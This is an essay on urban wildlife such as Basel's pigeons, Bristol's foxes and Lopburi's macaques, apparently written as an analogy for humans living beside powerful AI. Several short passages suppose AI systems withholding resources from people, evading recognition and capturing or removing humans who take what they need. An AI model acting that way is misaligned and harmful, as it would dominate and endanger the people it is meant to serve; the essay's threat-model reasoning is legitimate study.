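The Swiss city of Basel has tried both killing pigeons and cutting their food. Between 1965 and 1985, people there shot or trapped more than 100,000 pigeons, with little or no effect on the population, according to the *Bericht der Umwelt-, Verkehrs- und Energiekommission* (2025), a report by a committee of the cantonal parliament, the Grosser Rat des Kantons Basel-Stadt. If the city had about 20,000 pigeons at the time, as it did in 1988, people were removing roughly a quarter of them each year, or about 5,000 birds.

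A short calculation suggests why this was not enough. If a share *m* of the pigeons dies naturally each year and each pair raises *b* surviving young, a population of *N* birds gains *Nb*/2 and loses *Nm*, so people have to remove *N*(*b*/2 − *m*) a year just to keep it steady. Haag-Wackernagel regards 20% as a fairly high natural death rate. At that rate, people would have to remove 30% of the population each year if each pair raised one chick, and 80% if each pair raised two. (His own figures are 50% and 100%, because he leaves out natural deaths.) The real requirement could be higher, because surviving pigeons, like surviving rats, breed faster.

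People can still reduce a flock by killing enough birds. The booklet cites an English team that killed 9,000 pigeons over three years to cut a flock from 2,600 to 1,300. The team killed an average of 3,000 birds a year, more than the flock contained at the start.

Few cities could do this today, because the public would object. In another Swiss city in the 1990s, pigeon catchers stunned the birds with bread soaked in schnapps before killing them. Some fell onto a busy road, where cars ran over them, and public protest ended the operation.

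### The campaign against feeding

In 1988 Basel began asking people to stop feeding pigeons. Its slogan was that protecting animals means not feeding pigeons, since crowded birds suffer from stress, disease and parasites. Within four years the population fell from more than 20,000 to less than half that. Connor, who reported on the project for *The Independent*, gives much smaller numbers that also roughly halved, from about 1,400 pigeons in 1988 to nearly 700 in 1992. These may be sample counts, not estimates for the whole city.

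Other measures besides the campaign could also have reduced the population. Officials trapped up to 20% of the pigeons each year so that they would not starve as food ran short. Staff at the city's nine lofts provided no food and removed about 1,500 eggs a year.

The lofts probably mattered least. Connor presented them as the solution, and a group called PiCAS later promoted similar ones in Britain and America. Dendroica objected in a 2006 blog post, *pigeon control*, that the Basel campaign relied heavily on social pressure, including residents harassing people who fed pigeons. The parliamentary committee's figures support this objection. In later years the lofts held about 10% of Basel's pigeons, whereas population models suggest that 95% would have to nest in lofts for the lofts to work alone.

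Trapping probably sped up the decline a good deal, unless hunger also killed many adults or drove them out of the city. A population that halves in four years shrinks by about 16% a year. If 20% of the birds died naturally each year and none were trapped, breeding would have to fail almost completely to cause that decline, with only one surviving chick a year for every 12 pairs. If trappers took another 15%, the population would shrink just as fast with one chick for every two or three pairs.

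But Basel had killed pigeons at a similar or higher rate for 20 years without much effect. Numbers also stayed low after the city stopped trapping, and in 2016 Haag-Wackernagel put them at 5,000 to 8,000. In the control equation for rats, the smaller food supply lowered *K*, and trapping helped the population reach its new level sooner. Haag-Wackernagel helped run the campaign, so his assessment of it calls for some caution. However, Lucerne ran a project modelled on Basel's, and regular counts there fell from 7,000 pigeons to between 2,000 and 3,000 in five years.

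Less food can reduce a pigeon population without starving many adults. When a port on the Rhine closed, one colony lost most of its food. Haag-Wackernagel and his colleagues found that its birds were healthier than those in a colony with a regular supply. Many pairs had stopped breeding, some for years, because they had to spend most of the day looking for food. The weakest birds may have died or left before anyone examined them, so the comparison doesn't prove the loss was harmless.

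A sudden loss of food can be worse. For at least 20 years, a Basel pensioner, called M in the booklet, bought grain for the pigeons, probably out of his small pension. He and a friend put out up to 40 kg a day, enough for about 1,330 birds at 30 g each. If Basel had fewer than 10,000 pigeons at the time, that was enough food for more than an eighth of them. M died in 2006, and several pigeons died of undernourishment in the following weeks. The booklet doesn't cover the rest, but most of them presumably found food elsewhere.

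### Did Singapore's pigeons die or move away?

In April 2020 Singapore allowed only takeaway at its hawker centres, open-sided food halls where pigeons live on scraps. *Restricted human activities shift the foraging strategies of feral pigeons (Columba livia)* (Fawthrop et al., 2021) examined how this lockdown affected pigeons and three other bird species. It found that the number of pigeons at the centres fell by more than half, probably because there was less food.

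A larger survey, *Data from: Urban bird commensals maintain coexistence under extreme food shortages*, followed the same event for longer. It covered 63 hawker centres, and the researchers analysed 56 of them. One person counted feral pigeons, Javan mynas and house crows in late 2019, during two periods without dining in 2020 and 2021, and again in September 2021, when the government began making customers return their trays. Pigeon and myna counts fell significantly when diners were absent. Enforcing tray return also kept birds away, so a fairly small change in how people clear their tables seems to affect bird numbers.

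But these counts don't show whether the missing pigeons died or left. The surveyor counted unmarked birds inside each centre and within 10 metres of it, so a dead pigeon and one feeding two streets away would both be missing from the count. The pigeons that remained fed more on the grass verges outside, so others probably went further. The first lockdown count also came only four to six weeks after the closure, which is rather soon for failed breeding to halve a population.

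Researchers could settle the question by marking birds, counting them across whole neighbourhoods, or counting again soon after the centres reopened. Pigeons need about seven weeks from laying an egg to a chick that can fly, so any faster recovery would have to come from birds returning. Without such evidence, the Singapore result shows that pigeons follow food, but does not show that closing food halls halves the city's pigeon population.

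The Conversation's *How COVID lockdowns triggered changes in peregrine falcon diets* reports that the share of pigeons in London peregrines' diet fell by 15% during lockdowns, while the falcons caught more starlings and parakeets. Pigeons probably became scarcer near the nests, though they may have moved elsewhere rather than declined in number. If they did become scarcer there, the loss of human food affected the falcons indirectly, by leaving them fewer pigeons to hunt.

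### Crows in Tokyo and Kenya

In Tokyo, large-billed crows tear open the rubbish bags that residents leave out for collection. In 2001 the metropolitan government began trapping and killing the crows, and people increasingly covered their rubbish with nets or put it in closed containers. The government counted roughly 36,000 crows that year and well under half as many two decades later.

Tokyo took both measures at the same time, so we can't tell from the totals how much each contributed. Trapping may have been more effective there than in Basel, because crows usually raise one brood a year, while pigeons can breed all year. But, as with rats, trapping alone would have had to continue indefinitely to keep numbers down.

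The house crow, a smaller species from South Asia, is even more closely tied to people and rarely lives far from them. Ships carried it to many ports around the Indian Ocean, where it raids the nests of native birds. On the Kenyan coast, poisoning greatly reduced house crows around Malindi and Watamu in the early 2000s, but they came back after the poisoning stopped. In 2024 the Kenyan authorities announced a plan to kill a million of them by the end of the year. To tell whether the campaign had worked, someone would have to count the live crows several years later as well as the dead ones, because survivors breed and other crows arrive from untreated towns.

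Singapore has shot and trapped house crows too. Its Ministry of National Development now describes one approach to both crows and pigeons that combines reducing their food, changing their habitat and controlling their numbers. The ministry says a recent study by the national parks agency confirmed that human food is a key driver of their population growth. In the hawker centre survey, though, house crows did not decline significantly when the diners left.

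### Remembering a face

Crows can also learn which people are dangerous. John Marzluff and his team at the University of Washington tested this on wild American crows around Seattle. They wore a distinctive rubber mask while trapping, ringing and releasing 7 to 15 crows at each of several sites. Later, people walked through the same sites wearing either that mask or one that no trapper had worn.

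Before the trapping, few crows reacted to the first mask. Afterwards, many scolded whoever wore it, and sometimes gathered in a mob. They did this regardless of the wearer's height or age, and picked out the mask even in a crowd. They largely ignored the other mask and the unmasked trappers. The crows still reacted to the first mask more than two years later.

Crows that the team had never caught also scolded the mask. Some had probably watched the trapping, but others learned later from the birds around them, and young crows learned from their parents. At one site, scolding doubled in frequency over five years and spread at least 1.2 km from where the crows were trapped. Crows that had been trapped were better than the others at telling the dangerous mask from harmless ones.

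Pigeons can recognise people too. In a Paris park, researchers had two people in differently coloured coats feed the pigeons, and one of them also chased the birds away. The pigeons learned to avoid her, and still avoided her after she stopped chasing them and the two people swapped coats. Haag-Wackernagel says that pigeons also learn quickly to avoid traps and areas where people shoot. Crows have also passed a warning about a particular face to birds that had never experienced the danger, but researchers haven't shown this in pigeons.

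Many crows can learn who is dangerous from one bird's escape, which should make them harder to trap repeatedly. This knowledge did not prevent their decline in Tokyo, and it does not replace food that people have locked away. The crows in Seattle also responded to the mask rather than the person wearing it, so a trapper could avoid recognition by changing appearance. An AI system that acted through many different machines could do this more easily than a person can.

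### Feeders, landlords and voters

People who feed pigeons often live in the same building as people who clean up after them. Haag-Wackernagel describes a block of flats where a departing tenant left an attic window open. Within three years about 30 adult pigeons were living in the attic, partly because another tenant threw food scraps into the yard. Insects from the nests then got into the kitchen below, and the owner had to pay a pest controller 15,000 francs to clean the attic.

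He says that many feeders are lonely older people who can't keep pets. Some property owners demand that the city shoot pigeons over minor fouling. M's feeding brought him into conflict with neighbours and the police. People slashed his tyres and shot at his car, and in August 2006, shortly before he died, his landlord gave him notice.

Basel banned the feeding of free-living pigeons in July 2020, and its pigeon lofts closed the same year. In *Beantwortung Anfrage Friedl* (2021), a reply to a parliamentary question, the cantonal government called the lofts ineffective and expensive and mentioned complaints from residents and neighbourhood associations about excessive feeding in some districts. The ban has been hard to enforce. According to Swissinfo's *Coo d'état*, the police had issued only eight fines by 2024, and people were still feeding pigeons very often. In Zurich, organised groups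 have kept feeding pigeons since a ban took effect there in 2023.

Opponents of these bans think they are cruel. Wild beim Wild's *Pigeons Switzerland*, a page on a campaign site, argues that city pigeons inherited the urge to breed from domestic birds and will go on breeding even when food is short. If so, a ban starves chicks instead of reducing the number that hatch. Many of the pigeons near the closed port did stop breeding, which is evidence against this. But a strict ban across a whole city could leave pigeons with less other food than the port's closure did.

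The dispute in Basel led to a public vote. Campaigners collected 3,035 signatures for a plan to reduce the population to 3,000–4,000 birds by feeding pigeons in supervised lofts and replacing their eggs with dummies. The plan would have kept the feeding ban elsewhere, provided veterinary care for sick pigeons and forbidden killing except in special cases. Parliament proposed a cheaper four-year trial instead. Kanton Basel-Stadt's *Darüber stimmen wir am 14. Juni 2026 ab* (2026), the voter booklet, describes five lofts, a budget of 830,000 francs and permission to kill pigeons at the worst-affected places.

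Voters rejected the campaigners' plan by 40,630 to 23,084 and accepted the trial by 41,519 to 19,756, according to Regierungsrat des Kantons Basel-Stadt's *Abstimmung vom 14. Juni 2026; kantonale Vorlagen; Validierung* (2026). About 36% of those voting on the campaigners' plan therefore supported a near-total ban on killing pigeons. The vote is an imperfect measure of how many people like pigeons, because cost and doubts about lofts would also have influenced it. Both plans aimed to reduce the number of pigeons in the city, not to remove them all.

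A few generous people could feed a large share of Basel's pigeons, so the birds have not needed the whole city to tolerate them. Similarly, people in a world with many AI systems might survive even if only a few of those systems were willing to supply them. They would then depend on those systems keeping their goodwill and their access to resources, as M's pigeons depended on an 89-year-old man with a small pension. If the AI systems were all copies of one model, or all answered to one controller, they might not differ in their willingness, and a single decision could then end the supply everywhere.

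## Urban foxes and town monkeys: larger animals living among people

Humans breed far too slowly to replace their losses as rats, cockroaches and pigeons do, so larger animals may be a better guide to how people would fare beside AI. A vixen has one litter a year, usually of four or five cubs, and a macaque normally has one infant at a time. Both are also easy to see, so people could find them easily if they wanted to remove them. Yet foxes are common in British cities, and macaques live in many Asian towns.

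### How foxes settled in British cities

People began recording foxes in Birmingham, Bristol, London and other British cities over a century ago, according to *Skull morphology diverges between urban and rural populations of red foxes* (Parsons, Rigg and colleagues, 2020). Foxes are usually said to have moved in mainly between the world wars, when builders surrounded many cities with low-density suburbs. The large gardens gave foxes somewhere to rest by day and plenty to eat at night.

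Soulsbury, Iossa and colleagues (2007), in *The impact of sarcoptic mange Sarcoptes scabiei on the British fox*, report that urban foxes very rarely raid dustbins. They live mostly on wild rodents and birds, invertebrates, fruit, and food that householders put out for them. The mix varies, and Parsons and colleagues cite research from Oxford in which scavenged food made up 37% or more of the diet. Bins that foxes can't open would therefore affect foxes much less than New York's bins seem to have affected rats.

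Food from people still affects how many foxes a city has. In the part of Bristol that Soulsbury and colleagues studied most closely, density rose from 7.8 adults per square kilometre in 1990 to 37.0 in 1994, which they attribute to more food. If householders stopped feeding foxes, Bristol would probably still have some, but fewer. City foxes are synanthropes that could mostly manage without handouts, and the species also lives all over the countryside.

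### Why councils gave up culling

For decades after the Second World War, councils in London and some other cities paid people to trap and shoot foxes. Most had given up by the 1980s. The usual explanation is that culling cost money without lowering numbers, because other foxes soon took over any empty territory. Guns and poison are also hard to use safely among gardens and pets, and many residents liked the foxes.

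The Bristol research makes this explanation believable. Before 1994, about 63% of young males and 36% of young females left their birth territory, and half of the males went more than three territories away. A young fox from a nearby territory could therefore replace a dead one within a year. Between 1990 and 1994 the population grew by about 48% a year, so a cull would have had to remove roughly a third of the foxes every year to stop the growth. Cars were already killing many foxes, and caused 62% of the deaths with a known cause.

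Shooting has not eliminated foxes from the countryside either. *National Gamebag Census & Tracking Mammals Partnership*, from the British game and wildlife charity GWCT, shows that the number of foxes killed per unit area tripled between 1961 and 2009. Better methods, such as spotlights for night shooting, explain some of the rise, so foxes did not necessarily become three times as common. But gamekeepers could hardly have kept killing more for so long if the population had been collapsing. The charity cites an estimate of 357,000 foxes in the United Kingdom.

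### Mange in Bristol

Sarcoptic mange, a disease caused by mites that burrow into the skin, reduced Bristol's fox population as no cull had. Infected foxes lose their fur, waste away, and in a population new to the disease usually die within three or four months. Between 1977 and 1993, Soulsbury and colleagues examined more than 4,500 Bristol foxes without finding a case. In the winter of 1993, a young male left the north-west of the city, probably caught mange from rural foxes, and brought it back in the spring.

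By March 1995 the disease had spread across the whole city. Every adult fox living in the main study area died within two years, and by spring 1996 the only fox there was a newcomer. Density in the area had fallen by 98%, from 37.0 adults per square kilometre to 0.7. Across the city it fell by more than 95%.

Soulsbury and colleagues reject newspapers' suggestion that new wheeled bins had left the foxes hungry and prone to disease. Foxes hardly used the old bins, and many of those examined before the outbreak had visible fat. The foxes almost disappeared even though they had enough food and nobody was trying to remove them.

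It would be natural to blame crowding, since density was exceptionally high when mange arrived. But *Sarcoptic mange and the demography of the red fox* found, by modelling the outbreak, that transmission depended on social contact and not on density. <br>

If the model is right, mange could keep spreading as foxes became scarce, because each fox still met its own family. The simulated population recovered only if some foxes had genetic resistance and others arrived from far away.

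Recovery was slow. In spring 2004 density was 5.5 adults per square kilometre, which was 15% of the 1994 peak but 71% of the 1990 level. This implies growth of about 29% a year from 1996, though the figure is rough because it starts from one fox. In Sweden, where mange cut fox density by up to 95%, numbers stayed low for 15–20 years. After a cull, foxes from neighbouring areas can move in, but mange had killed those foxes too.

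### Shorter snouts in cities

Genetic changes caused by city life might show in these animals' bodies. Parsons and colleagues photographed fox skulls collected between 1971 and 1973, 75 from London and 36 from more rural places nearby, and compared the positions of dozens of points on each. Urban foxes had shorter, wider snouts and smaller braincases than rural foxes, and their males and females differed less in skull shape. A short jaw closes more slowly but with more force, which could suit an animal that eats discarded food instead of catching voles.

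The researchers had expected city foxes to have larger braincases, because they thought urban life demands more problem-solving, but they found smaller ones. They also argue that the urban change follows the main line along which fox species differ from one another. This argument seems weak, because the angles they measured between the two directions were 90° and 97°, about what unrelated directions would give.

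The skulls are good evidence that foxes in London differed from those outside the city, but they can't establish that the difference evolved as an adaptation. A few founders with short snouts could have produced it by chance, or softer food could have altered how cubs' jaws grew. Nobody has tested whether the trait is inherited. Comparing foxes from other cities would help, as would raising urban and rural cubs on the same diet.

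Apostolov, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking domestication signals across populations of North American raccoons*, looked for the same pattern in photographs the public had uploaded to the website iNaturalist. They kept one picture per contributor, which left 19,495, but only 249 showed a raccoon's head in profile clearly enough to measure. Their main analysis used 172 of these, taken between 2020 and 2024. Snouts were 3.56% shorter relative to the head in urban counties than in rural ones.

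A difference this large would turn up by chance about one time in 22 (*p* = 0.045) if there were no real difference. It is also less than half the typical variation between individual raccoons once climate and latitude are taken into account. The study classifies raccoons crudely, counting one in the woods of a metropolitan county as urban, and has no genetic data. The result is worth following up but doesn't show that raccoons are evolving.

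Apostolov's team interprets the shorter snouts as an early sign of domestication. On this theory, animals that are less afraid of people do better in towns, and selection for tameness reduces certain embryonic cells that help form the face. The best-known support comes from a Russian experiment that bred farm foxes for tameness. But Kistner, Zink and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, found that the tame foxes' skulls barely differed from those of farm foxes not selected for tameness. Both groups differed more from wild foxes than from each other. Short snouts are therefore poor evidence of selection for tameness.

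### Macaques that do well near people

Monkeys are closer to humans in how they breed and live. In 1989 Alison Richard and two colleagues divided the macaques, a group of about twenty Asian and North African species, into those that prosper near human settlements and those that do not. They called the first group "weed" macaques, because weeds also do best on ground that people have disturbed. The weed macaques include the rhesus and long-tailed macaques. The lion-tailed macaque, which lives in the rainforests of south-west India, is in the other group.

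The label describes the difference but doesn't explain it. Still, all macaques are intelligent, sociable and good with their hands, so these abilities can't be enough for an animal to thrive beside people. Humans have the same abilities, and couldn't rely on them alone to thrive beside AI.

With regular food and few predators, a weed macaque population can grow steadily. At the Ubud Monkey Forest, a temple site in Bali where staff feed long-tailed macaques every day, the population rose from 754 in 2017 to 1,059 in 2019, according to *Tubectomy of Pregnant and Non-pregnant Female Balinese Macaques*. *Effect of Infant Presence on Social Networks* gives 1,099 for 2020 and average growth of 12% a year. The population grew even though staff had sterilised 136 females under a programme that began in 2017.

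### Common in towns, endangered overall

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the main global list of threatened species, moved the long-tailed macaque from vulnerable to endangered in 2022 and confirmed the listing in October 2025. The new assessment gives an inferred population decline of 50–70% over three generations, or 30 years, according to Aarhus University's *Research contributes to updating the IUCN Red List for the long-tailed macaque*. That is a loss of roughly 2–4% a year, mainly through deforestation, hunting, trade and conflict with people.

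Malene Friis Hansen, who led the assessment, argues that people overestimate how many long-tailed macaques there are because they see them around towns and temples. In Mongabay's *IUCN upholds long-tailed macaques endangered status after complaint* (2025), she describes human settlements as part of the species' habitat. The article also reports that the monkeys are getting harder to find in forests, and that forest loss pushed them into towns. An increase in town monkeys can therefore be a sign that the species is declining.

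The National Association for Biomedical Research (NABR), an American lobby group, challenged the listing in 2023. Its members need monkeys for drug testing, and stricter protection could limit the supply. The IUCN found no breach of its conflict-of-interest rules, but accepted that the original assessment contained some emotive language.

The critics' scientific objection deserves an answer, whoever pays for it. The Foundation for Biomedical Research's *Groundbreaking review on long-tailed macaque conservation status* reports that Ray Hilborn and David Smith reviewed the literature cited for the 2022 listing and concluded that none of it presented data showing the decline. NABR's *New review of long-tailed macaque population recommends two steps for accurate reassessment* (2025) describes a later article arguing that the IUCN relied on work that seriously underestimates the number of macaques.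 Some local populations are large. *Long-Tailed Macaque (Macaca fascicularis) Contraception Methods* cites an estimate of 127,050 for Peninsular Malaysia and links recent growth there to household food waste.

A substantial decline is likely, given how much forest the region has lost, but its size is uncertain. Hansen herself calls for regular, systematic counts. An animal can decline in its native range while multiplying where people have introduced it, so a species can be both endangered and invasive, although NABR's president also thinks it absurd to call a species both.

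The trade also puts macaques in a danger that rats rarely face, because people have found a use for their bodies. During the pandemic, drug companies wanted more monkeys just as China stopped exporting them, and Cambodia's exports rose by 99% between 2019 and 2020. Mongabay reports that poachers earned up to $200 for each wild monkey they sold to breeding farms, which exported some as captive-bred.

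### Lopburi before and after the tourists

The Thai city of Lopburi and its monkeys depended on each other. Long-tailed macaques lived around a Khmer temple, Phra Prang Sam Yot, and a nearby shrine. Pookasook (2024) reported for Reuters that residents believed the monkeys brought good fortune, fed them casually and held an annual fruit banquet for them, which drew tourists. Smithsonian Magazine's *When monkeys move to town* connects people's tolerance of town monkeys with Buddhism in Thailand, and with the monkey god Hanuman among Hindus.

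When the pandemic stopped tourism in 2020, the monkeys lost much of their food. Troops fought in the streets, and residents fed them fizzy drinks, cereal and sweets to prevent clashes, according to Taipei Times (2020). Over the next few years the monkeys took over buildings and snatched bags that might contain food. Some residents put bars on their homes, and police carried slingshots.

There is no clear sign that the number of monkeys fell. *Antimicrobial resistance profiles in bacterial species isolated from fecal samples* cites a pre-pandemic estimate of 2,080 monkeys in an area of about 0.09 km² in the old town. A wildlife department survey in July 2023 found 2,206, according to The Nation's *Monkey population in Lopburi's old town surpasses 2,200* (2023). The two counts covered somewhat different sites, so the population could have fallen modestly and recovered between them. But the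 loss of tourists evidently changed the monkeys' behaviour more than their numbers.

Sterilisation had not solved the problem. The authorities restarted a programme in June 2020 after a three-year pause, aiming to treat 500 animals, but sterilised monkeys still eat and can live for many more years. In 2024 the authorities turned to mass capture. Bangkok Post's *Monkey catchers beat target* reports that an operation launched on 5 June caught about 1,150 monkeys in seven days, more than its ten-day target. If the city had between 2,200 and 3,000 monkeys at the time, that was roughly 40–50% of them. At Ubud's growth rate, a population would take about six years to recover from losing half its members.

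The reported totals differ. Pookasook put the number in captivity at around 1,600 in November 2024, while The Thaiger's *Lop Buri's got a monkey on its back* gives more than 2,400 captured that year. The difference may be due to captures after Pookasook's count, or to monkeys that died, escaped or were released. According to The Thaiger, a shortage of cages had delayed the work, and a new round would begin in March 2025, aiming to catch 500 to 800 monkeys.

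By July 2026 the municipal shelter held about 3,500 monkeys, according to Thai Examiner's *Lopburi monkeys escape and counterattack in the war between humans and primates* (2026). That is more than the 2023 survey found in the whole old town, so the survey may have missed many, or the total may include births and monkeys from elsewhere. A troop had just broken out through a cage roof and damaged about 15 properties. The mayor said the possible causes included hunger, heat, overcrowding or a wish to roam, according to Khaosod English's *Nearly 100 monkeys escape enclosure in Lopburi overnight* (2026). Officers soon recaptured more than 130, so the first estimate of nearly 100 escaped monkeys was probably too low.

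Most of Lopburi's macaques are now in cages, and Thailandblog's *In Lopburi draait Phra Prang Sam Yot nu om de tempel* (2026) recommends the temple for its architecture. The caged monkeys are no longer synanthropes, because people confine and feed them. A government vet told Pookasook that the aim was to neuter every monkey. If that happens, the captive population will die out without anyone killing the monkeys. Some residents would rather keep a few in the streets, and one shopkeeper suggested "just a hundred or two" for tourists to photograph.

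People in Lopburi had long tolerated the monkeys, both for religious reasons and because they were profitable, but that tolerance ended within about four years. The monkeys had lost their food and began taking what they needed. People who had lived on an AI system's by-products would probably do the same if the supply stopped, and a system that had ignored them until then would have a reason to act. Catching those people might not be hard either, since Lopburi seems to have been limited more by a lack of cages than by difficulty finding monkeys.

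### Why there are no city apes

Apart from humans, no great ape has become an abundant city animal. One explanation is that they breed slowly. An orangutan mother typically waits seven or eight years between births. Apes also need a lot of food, much of it ripe fruit, and most live in forests that people are clearing. Adults are strong enough to injure or kill a person, so people are less likely to tolerate them nearby. People also hunt apes for meat, and apes catch human diseases. These explanations are hard to separate because most apply to every great ape.

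The chimpanzees of Bossou, in Guinea, came about as close as any chimpanzees to living like town monkeys. They live in a small forest beside a village and take crops from its fields, and local people traditionally regard them as sacred. But the group has shrunk from about twenty animals to fewer than ten. A respiratory epidemic killed several in 2003, some left, and few if any chimpanzees arrived from elsewhere to replace them. The group was small, isolated and slow to breed, so food and local tolerance were not enough to sustain it.

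The table shows how much breeding speed affects recovery after a disaster. It uses the rate at which Bristol's foxes recovered, the growth rate of Ubud's monkeys, and 3% a year for humans, which is high for a whole country. It assumes that each population grows at a constant rate and has room to do so.

| Population | Growth per year | Years to double | Years to recover from a 98% loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
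| Bristol foxes | 29% | 3 | 15 |
| Ubud macaques | 12% | 6 | 35 |
| Humans | 3% | 23 | 132 |

Humans can have children closer together than other apes can, eat a much wider range of foods and live in almost any climate, so the absence of chimpanzees in cities doesn't mean that people would fail to live this way. But even a human population that would otherwise grow 3% a year would shrink if its host removed one person in thirty annually.

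## Which species adapt, which vanish, and what the cases share

Most of the animals described so far did well near people at some point, which is why they were studied as synanthropes. Drawing lessons from them alone would be survivorship bias, the mistake of looking only at successes and assuming that whatever they share caused the success. Rats, crows and town monkeys are all clever, for example, but to learn whether cleverness helps, we also need to know how many clever animals disappeared from cities.

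### How many species live in cities

The share is lowest for mammals. In *One strategy does not fit all*, Santini, González‐Suárez and colleagues (2018) searched the literature and found 190 species regularly recorded in towns and cities, about 3.4% of all mammals. Of these, 39 only visit, usually from nearby countryside, and another 46 count as visitors in some studies and residents in others. That leaves 105 clear residents, or just under 2% of mammals.

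*A global analysis of the impacts of urbanization* (Aronson, La Sorte and colleagues, 2014) compiled bird lists for 54 cities and plant lists for 110. The cities contained 2,041 of the world's 10,052 bird species (20%) and about 5% of its vascular plants, the group that includes trees, grasses and ferns. Adding more cities would raise both shares. The rock pigeon, house sparrow, European starling and barn swallow were the only birds that lived in more than 80% of the cities, so they are very unrepresentative of birds as a whole.

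People often quote another result from the same paper, that cities keep only 8% of native bird species and 25% of native plant species. These percentages compare the number of species per square kilometre, not the share of species that survive, and they seem implausible. Aronson and colleagues compared each city's birds with those in a map cell of 3,091 km² around its centre. The median city had 0.5 bird species per km². If that were 8% of the natural density, a typical cell would contain about 19,000 bird species, nearly twice as many as exist. The plant figures imply about 160,000 native species in a cell of 12,100 km², more than half of the world's total. Combining medians gives only a rough estimate, but that can't explain such a large gap, so it is safer not to rely on either percentage.

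Neate-Clegg, Tonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Traits shaping urban tolerance in birds differ around the world*, scored 3,768 bird species in 137 cities by how closely each was associated with urban areas. According to Lab Manager, they used more than 125 million sightings, and the species they scored make up about 35% of all bird species. That 35% includes species that scored badly, so it isn't a survival rate.

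None of these figures gives the chance that a species will survive when people build a city where it lives. Many species live nowhere near a city, and nobody knows how they would do in one. A better estimate would start from the species that lived on the site before the city, as Blair's Californian bird survey tried to do. *Negative effects of urbanization on plants* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2023) pooled 163 observations from 34 articles and found that urbanisation harmed native species and favoured introduced ones. The species that were there first seem to do worse than the average for all city species suggests.

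### How trait studies work

Trait studies deal with survivorship bias by comparing species that live in cities with species that don't. Researchers decide which species count as urban, look up their body size, diet, litter size and so on in databases, and estimate how each trait changes the odds of being urban. In its simplest form, the model is

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bx*

where *p* is the probability that a species is urban, *x* is the trait measured in standard deviations, and *a* and *b* are numbers that the researchers estimate from the data. An increase of one standard deviation in the trait multiplies the odds by *e*^*b*. If *b* is 0.7, the odds double, which would raise a species' chance of being urban from 5% to nearly 10%.

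Two related species of rat may both have large litters and live in cities because they inherited the same way of life, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. Traits also affect each other. For example, large mammals tend to have small litters. Santini and colleagues used phylogenetic path analysis, which accounts for shared ancestry and separates a trait's direct effect from its effect through other traits. They compared 32 models for each group of mammals and averaged those that fitted about equally well.

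A trait common among urban species need not have evolved in cities. Menke, Booth and colleagues (2010), in *Is It Easy to Be Urban?*, compared 49 nests of the odorous house ant, a species native to North America. City ants were most closely related to ants in nearby natural habitats, so the species must have moved into cities many times. Its colonies ranged from about 50 workers in an acorn to millions around the buildings of a college campus. Colonies with several queens, which can grow very large, also occurred in the wild, so the ants could apparently form such colonies before they moved into cities.

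### Mammals, order by order

Among bats, rodents, carnivores and primates, species with larger litters were more likely to live in cities, but Santini and colleagues go slightly too far when they say that all urban mammals have larger litters than their non-urban relatives. In the best-supported models for residents, the coefficient for litter size was 0.70 for bats, 0.64 for rodents, 0.52 for carnivores and 0.21 for primates. If these are ordinary log odds, an increase of one standard deviation in litter size multiplies the odds of living in cities by about 2.0, 1.9, 1.7 and 1.2, respectively. For insectivores, such as shrews, the best model included no direct effect of any trait. For ungulates (hoofed mammals), which the researchers could study only as visitors, the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

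The suggested reason is that cars, pets and people kill many animals in cities, so species that replace their losses quickly do better. This is plausible, but the researchers did not measure death rates.

The other traits vary a good deal between orders:

- **Bats** account for 78 of the 190 urban species. They usually have one pup a year, but many urban species have two and some have up to four. Long, narrow wings, which suit fast flight in the open, may also help.
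- **Carnivores** that live in cities tend to have more varied diets (0.57). Those that visit have larger brains for their size, with coefficients between 0.47 and 1.71 in different models, but brain size does not appear in the best model for residents.
- **Rodents** that live in cities wean their young later (0.72). Larger bodies, larger brains and varied diets appear in some of the models, mostly with wide margins of error. The researchers had expected city rodents to be small, because small animals can hide more easily.
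- **Primates** that live in cities wean their young earlier (−0.50), and most belong to species that often have twins, such as marmosets. The coefficient for brain size in the best model was 0.15, with a standard error of 0.30, so it could easily be zero.

Macaques, with their single infants, are therefore not typical of city primates.

### Birds give a different answer

*Ecological and life history traits predict urban tolerance in North American birds* (Fanelli, Bonier and Martin, 2026) found no relation across 431 species between the number of eggs a bird lays in a year and how well it tolerates cities. Tolerant birds were smaller and longer-lived. A species' transformed tolerance score fell by 0.118 for each standard deviation increase in body mass and rose by 0.090 for each standard deviation increase in lifespan. Habitat made a larger difference. Birds that breed in many habitats averaged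 1.67 on this scale, compared with 1.01 for birds of northern conifer forests. Year-round residents averaged 1.50 and migrants 1.21.

The worldwide survey by Neate-Clegg and colleagues also found that city birds tend to be smaller, longer-lived and less territorial, according to The Revelator. A broad diet mattered more in temperate cities, and the ability to use many habitats mattered more in tropical ones.

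The results for birds and mammals may differ because the researchers measured success differently. Santini and colleagues recorded whether a mammal used cities at all, whereas Fanelli and colleagues estimated how common each bird was in urban parts of its range. The difference could also be real. In some city bird populations, adults survive better than they do elsewhere but fewer young survive, which would favour a long life over many eggs. This is mildly encouraging for humans, who live long and breed slowly, but most of these birds don't face a campaign to remove them.

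Earlier bird studies also disagree on breeding, and on almost every other trait. *Life history and nesting traits reflect urban tolerance in coastal birds* lists past studies in which large size helped, hurt, had no effect or had mixed effects. The Wildlife Society's *Urban wildlife finds different strategies to survive city life* describes a worldwide project on birds, bats, bees, amphibians and reptiles. The researchers expected one typical set of urban traits but found several.

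Fanelli and colleagues cite a study that found urban tolerance did not protect North American birds from population decline. The house sparrow, for example, has declined even though it is widespread in cities.

### Deciding which species count as urban

All these results depend on which species count as urban, and the African bat study shows that this can be hard to decide. Marsden, Vosloo and Schoeman (2023), in *Urban tolerance is phylogenetically constrained and mediated by pre‐adaptations in African bats*, began with 219 insect-eating species but had enough data on only 54. They used wing shape and roosting habits, rather than counts in cities, to class 23 as avoiders, 19 as adapters and 12 as exploiters. Only 24 of the 54 species had been recorded in towns, so at least seven of the 31 adapters and exploiters had no urban record.

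Marsden and colleagues tested which traits mattered using the urban records rather than the three classes. Bats that use only one type of roost had about 87% lower odds of living in towns than bats that use three or more. The paper reports that high wing loading, a bat's weight relative to its wing area, helps, but the coefficient is negative, which would mean that it hurts.

Santini and colleagues also point out that a species from remote tropical forest may be classed as non-urban only because no city is nearby. If some of these species would do well in cities, comparing urban with non-urban species understates how much a species' traits affect whether it can live in cities.

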